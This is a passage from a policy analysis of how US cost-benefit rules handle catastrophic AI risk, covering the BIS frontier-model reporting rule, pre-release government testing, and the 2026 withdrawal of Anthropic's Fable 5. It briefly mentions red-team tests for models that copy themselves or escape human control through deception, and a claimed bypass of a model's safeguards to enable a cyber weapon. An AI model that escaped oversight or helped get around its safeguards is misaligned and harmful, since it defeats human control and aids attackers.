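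Risk aversion also affects how an agency weighs a catastrophe against the benefits of AI. If a technology would either double everyone's consumption or destroy 90% of it, a risk-neutral analyst would accept the gamble as long as the chance of disaster was below 53%. At an elasticity of 1.4, the limit is 14%, because the extra consumption would go to people who were already better off.

### The dismal theorem

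In this formula, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. The amount people would give up to avoid the risk is limited to everything they have, but the formula reaches that limit for any chance of a total loss, however small. A society that followed it would surrender all its consumption to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of losing all of it, so the formula is useless as advice.

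Martin Weitzman, the economist who made the case for declining discount rates, described a more general version of this problem in a 2009 paper on climate change. He considered catastrophes whose probability falls only slowly as they get worse, which gives the distribution a "fat tail". Extreme events are too rare for limited data to rule out such a tail. If the harm to utility also grows fast enough, the average harm over all outcomes is infinite, and the analysis justifies giving up any finite amount of present consumption for a little more guaranteed consumption in the future. He called this the dismal theorem. He concluded that the result of a cost-benefit analysis can depend almost entirely on assumptions about the most extreme outcomes, and he didn't recommend unlimited spending.

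William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in 2011 that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. He pointed out that a society with such preferences would pay unlimited amounts to remove a tiny chance of a killer asteroid, which no society does. If the analyst sets a limit on how bad the worst outcome can be, the answer is finite again.

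Nordhaus's reply removes the infinity, but the analyst still has to choose a limit on the worst case. In the table above, the value of avoiding the risk rises from 12% of consumption to 29% if the worst case leaves people with 0.1% of their consumption instead of 1%. OMB didn't tell agencies what limit to use.

### Should the main estimate include risk aversion?

Dudley thought agencies should keep expected values as their central estimate. She argued that a regulation affects large populations, so the average result over many trials matters most, even if an individual facing a single gamble would be more cautious. She also considered risk aversion a bias, and thought the draft was inconsistent because OMB told agencies elsewhere in it to correct for people's biases. She warned that risk assessments often overstate danger on purpose, so adding risk aversion could count the same caution twice.

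Her argument about averages works well for car accidents, where one person's crash barely affects anyone else and the total is predictable, but not for a global catastrophe, which would hit everyone at once and can't be averaged over many trials. Risk aversion also isn't necessarily a bias, since it follows from the idea that a dollar matters more to someone who has less. Her warning about double counting is more serious for AI. An agency that starts from a deliberately pessimistic probability shouldn't add a further margin for risk aversion.

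Dudley also doubted that many agencies could do the calculations. OMB seems to have shared some of that concern. *Circular No. A-94* (2023), OMB's guidance on federal spending, called certainty equivalents the preferred method but urged agencies to "invest in the analytical capabilities" to calculate them.

After the revocation, an agency can still use a certainty equivalent if it explains why it departs from risk neutrality. But it can no longer cite OMB's default, so it would have to defend the formula and the elasticity on its own.

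### Does ordinary analysis already support more prevention?

Shulman and Thornley argue that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on risk aversion or a low discount rate. They consider a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion and assume it would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade.

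Such an event would kill at least five in nine people, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Shulman and Thornley multiply this by the value of a statistical life, which agencies derive from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of death. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7% for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the argument doesn't depend on how much weight future generations are given.

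On these assumptions, the package breaks even if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 0.06 percentage points, or 1 in 1,600. The weak point in the argument is whether the package would lower it that much. To support their estimate of 0.1 points, Shulman and Thornley imagine a vast number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and judge that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. That may well be right, but it is a judgment about how effective the measures would be, which break-even analysis leaves open.

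The evidence is better for pandemics, which account for most of the package's cost. One estimate put the damage from COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. Such pandemics have happened about once a century, which gives an analyst a starting point for estimating the probability. AI safety and governance make up at most $10 billion of the package, and the calculation shows little about whether any particular AI rule is worth its cost.

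The economist Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from a value of life that implies people would pay $100,000 each to avoid a 1% risk of death. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 per person per year, or roughly 5% of GDP. In most of the scenarios he models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified, even with no weight on the welfare of future generations. He told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that a 1% probability is enough to justify actions that are "economically large and meaningful".

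Jones notes that the 5% figure depends on how effective the spending is. The figure also applies the value of a statistical life beyond its usual range, since agencies usually estimate that value from risks of around 1 in 10,000 and $100,000 is more than annual US GDP per person. Still, both analyses make it hard to argue that cost-benefit analysis is inherently biased against preventing catastrophes, because the standard method supports large costs when the probability is 1% and the measure is reasonably effective.

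### Who would start the analysis?

Nobody has to do these calculations unless an agency proposes a rule. In *Catastrophic Risk Review*, Livermore (2022) considers this a bigger obstacle than any flaw in the method. OIRA reviews what agencies send it, so it can stop a bad rule but has little control over which problems agencies take up. Courts rarely force an agency to act. Livermore found no agency that leads on advanced AI the way the EPA does on climate change, and the officials who might act have little reason to focus on unlikely, global dangers that voters seldom think about.

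He proposes that OIRA lead a government-wide review to identify catastrophic risks and measures whose benefits justify their costs. The review would take public comments and could lead to new rules, research funding or proposals for Congress. OIRA has led smaller efforts like this. Under President George W. Bush, it sent agencies a dozen "prompt letters" suggesting action, one of which urged the Food and Drug Administration to move ahead with trans fat labels. Under President Obama, it led a search for outdated rules that produced several hundred proposed changes.

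Livermore admits that a review could draw staff away from more valuable work, and he wants Congress to give OIRA more money for it. Although a review wouldn't supply the missing probabilities, it would make someone compare the cost of acting on AI with the cost of doing nothing, which the current process requires only after an agency has decided to regulate.

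## What was calculated for the government's own AI measures?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 required the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from two groups. Companies developing a "dual-use foundation model", or showing an intent to develop one, had to report on their training plans, their security and their safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

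The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a broadly capable model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. These tasks included helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

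The order needed no regulatory impact analysis because it came from the president. The Commerce Department would have had to write one if it had carried out the order through a sufficiently expensive rule, but it started without a rule.

### A survey before a rule

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to enforce the act, including to study whether American industry can support the national defense. An earlier executive order had delegated this power to Commerce, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses it to survey industries such as weapons suppliers.

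On January 26, 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. The words "or otherwise" let it do this without proposing a regulation, so it published no regulatory impact analysis. But such a survey goes out of date and reaches only the companies BIS already knows about.

BIS proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, 2024. Each quarter, a company would have to tell BIS if it had carried out either of two activities or planned to within six months:

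- a training run using more than 10^26 computational operations
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training, and with network links faster than 300 gigabits per second.

A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum. At 40% of that maximum, the same number of operations would take about a month.

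After each notification, BIS would send the company questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions would have to cover the physical and digital security of the training process, who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. BIS was interested in tests of whether a model could find and exploit software flaws, copy itself, or help non-state groups obtain biological weapons. A company that stopped all reportable activity would have to confirm this for seven more quarters.

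The proposal did not require anyone to run a red-team test or wait for approval. A company could continue training and release its model while it answered the questions, so the rule would have caused little delay.

### An estimate of 5,000 hours

BIS gave only a few figures for the economic effects of its proposal. It estimated that the survey would take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents, and that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. A Commerce lawyer certified that the rule would not significantly affect a substantial number of small entities, because small companies can't afford enough computing power to exceed the thresholds. The certification excused BIS from a separate analysis the law requires for rules that burden small firms.

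The notice has no dollar total and no estimate of benefits. It also has no break-even calculation, although the 2023 version of Circular A-4, then in force, suggested one for catastrophes.

BIS labeled the proposed reporting rule a "significant regulatory action", so it was subject to OIRA review. That label alone didn't require a full analysis, and the rule was far below the threshold for one, which was then $200 million a year.

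BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year for 15 companies is about 333 hours each, or 83 hours per quarterly report. Assuming an hour of a lawyer's or engineer's time costs $200, the total is $1 million a year. At that cost, the rule breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of a $1 trillion loss by one in a million. The table shows how the result changes if BIS's estimate was much too low.

| Hours a year per company | Total cost for 15 companies | Break-even cut in the yearly probability of a $1 trillion loss |
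|---|---|---|
| 333 (BIS estimate) | $1 million | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 3,330 | $10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 33,300 | $100 million | 1 in 10,000 |

In the last row, each company employs about 17 people full time to answer BIS's questions, and the total is still only half the 2024 threshold for a full analysis.

### Who would act on a report?

A report prevents harm only if it reveals a danger that officials would otherwise have missed, someone acts on it in time, and the action works. A one-in-a-million threshold may therefore be harder to meet than it sounds.

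Suppose the yearly chance of a $1 trillion AI catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that a report would give officials a warning they would otherwise lack in one case out of ten, that they would act on one warning in ten, and that half of their actions would succeed. The rule would then cut the yearly probability by 1 in 200,000. That reduction is worth $5 million, five times what the rule costs. If officials acted on only one warning in 100, the benefit would fall to $500,000, less than the rule costs. These figures are invented, but they show that the result depends heavily on what the government does with the information. The 5,000 hours also don't include the costs of any action the government takes.

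The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described several uses for the reports. Officials could judge which models were safe and secure enough for military equipment, and whether the government needed to encourage the development of particular kinds of models. They could also prepare for hostile states or terrorists using AI, by investing in defenses or making sure that companies protected their models from theft. In a statement on the proposal, BIS called the information "vital" for ensuring that models meet strict safety standards. However, the rule set no such standards, and BIS did not explain what test result would lead it to act.

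Much of the notice's argument is about keeping the defense industry supplied with good AI, which reflects the statute BIS was using. The benefits of that supply could justify a $1 million cost even to someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is extremely unlikely. BIS could have made that case in a paragraph and included a break-even figure.

### What critics wanted changed

In *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (CCIA), the trade group also divided the estimate by 15 and argued that the resulting 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work, especially with a report due every quarter. CCIA wanted reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer follow-up questions, but offered no estimate of its own. It is probably right that the true figure was higher, since BIS could ask about almost anything related to safety or national security, but the table shows that even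 a hundredfold error would leave the rule fairly cheap.

CCIA's concern about security could matter more than the hours. Companies would have sent their notifications by email, and their answers would have described how they guard their most valuable models. BIS had not explained in detail how it would protect this information. A leak could help someone steal a model, which would increase the risk that the rule was meant to reduce. BIS acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it.

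Other critics questioned whether the rule would cover the right models. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar argued in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that thresholds based on computing power may miss highly capable models and could burden open-source projects. If developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, the rule would cost the same but have a smaller benefit. BIS could update the thresholds, but only after it noticed the problem.

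*Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends a voluntary channel through which individual employees and outside parties could also report to BIS. This could have raised the chance that BIS would learn something new from a report, because a company has little reason to volunteer the worst interpretation of its own tests.

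### After the order's revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The revocation was also a presidential order, so nobody had to estimate what the reports would have been worth.

BIS appears to have neither finalized nor formally withdrawn its proposal, so the January 2024 survey seems to be the only part of this reporting system that companies ever had to answer. The proposal rested on the Defense Production Act as well as on the order, so a later president could revive it without new legislation, as long as the act remains in force.

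### Early government access to new models

The Trump administration took a new interest in advanced models in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner 2026) had described the government's response as licensing in practice. Conner works at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

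The government's response began with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). It directed agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models were "covered". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

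Like Biden's order, this one needed no regulatory impact analysis, and it doesn't estimate costs or benefits. The only cost it assigns is that of publishing the order, which the Department of War pays. The Congressional Research Service noted that agencies had to rely on existing budgets and that it was unclear how they would pay for some of the work. It also warned that the framework could leave gaps if major developers declined to join or if the review was too short to find the risks.

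Delay could be the largest cost. If a new model is worth $1.2 billion a year more to the economy than the one it replaces, holding it back for 30 days costs about $100 million, the current threshold for a full analysis. A binding rule with the same effect would therefore probably need one. The cost could be close to zero if the government tests the model while the company is still finishing its own checks. It could also be higher, because the 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, and the public may have to wait longer.

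OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 is an example of such a delay. On June 26, 2026, OpenAI limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". On July 8, 12 days later, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, treats the episode as evidence that the framework is voluntary in name only. It calls the rules that Biden's order led to for AI and cloud companies small by comparison.

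One company's compliance doesn't prove that permission was required. According to a second article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without statutory authority. But the delay cost the same whether OpenAI agreed freely or felt threatened, and an analysis limited to formal rules would leave out that cost.

Outsiders can't check whether the framework includes a cost estimate. The White House finalised it in August but had not published it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration still declined to produce them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

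Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of the withheld records, which total 60 pages. The framework, dated July 31, 2026, is seven pages long, far too short for a full regulatory impact analysis. However, Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to the framework's text, terms, partners and legal basis, so a separate economic analysis could exist outside those 60 pages.

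### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter barring it from giving any foreign national access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic couldn't reliably separate its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The government lifted the controls at the end of June, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Fable 5 was available worldwide again. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) counts 18 days without the models.

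Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect immediately, without public notice or comment, and need no regulatory impact analysis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says Commerce sends them fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

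A broad rule on AI exports goes through a different process. Earlier in 2026, Commerce sent the White House budget office a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports worldwide. Commerce withdrew the draft in March, according to a notice on the office's website reported in Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The notice included no reasons, but the public could at least see from it that the draft had gone through review.

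No public estimate seems to exist. Commerce had a plausible reason to act quickly, because a cyberattack could come before a months-long review was finished. Describing a weakness publicly could also help attackers. Neither concern would have prevented officials from making a rough estimate privately, or from publishing one after they lifted the controls.

Any estimate would have had to start with how much the models added to the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described a narrow technique that had found a few minor, previously known software flaws, and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could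 find them too.

Both versions of Circular A-4 tell agencies to compare a rule with what would happen without it. If Anthropic was right, attackers could have used another model and the withdrawal prevented very little, but if Sacks was right, the withdrawal could have prevented serious harm. The letter gave no details of the security concern, so nobody outside the dispute can tell which account is more accurate.

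The cost is also unknown, but a rough calculation shows its possible scale. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had the withdrawn model. If 200 million people used it, and each lost 10 cents a day by having to switch to something else, the cost over 18 days would be $360 million. To break even, the withdrawal would have had to lower the chance of a $1 trillion loss by about 1 in 2,800. At a loss of $1 per person per day, the figure is 1 in 280. Commerce had published an estimate of the hours required by a reporting rule that cost perhaps $1 million, but it published nothing comparable for this order, which may have cost hundreds of times as much.

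The letter's legal basis is also in doubt. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that Commerce cited a regulation on military intelligence users in certain countries, although the order covered all foreign nationals. It also questions whether letting someone send prompts to a model counts as "releasing" its technology, since the user never sees the weights or the source code. A lawsuit filed on June 23 makes a similar argument, challenging the government's authority rather than its economics.

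Some of the cost may continue after the models return. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) argues that the settlement, reached through private letters, left no published standard for when the government will act or what will satisfy it. The think tank calls this uncertainty a "standing risk premium on frontier AI" and warns that companies may become less open about weaknesses if disclosing them can lead to a recall. Voluntary access would then be less useful, because the government depends on developers to tell it what they have found.
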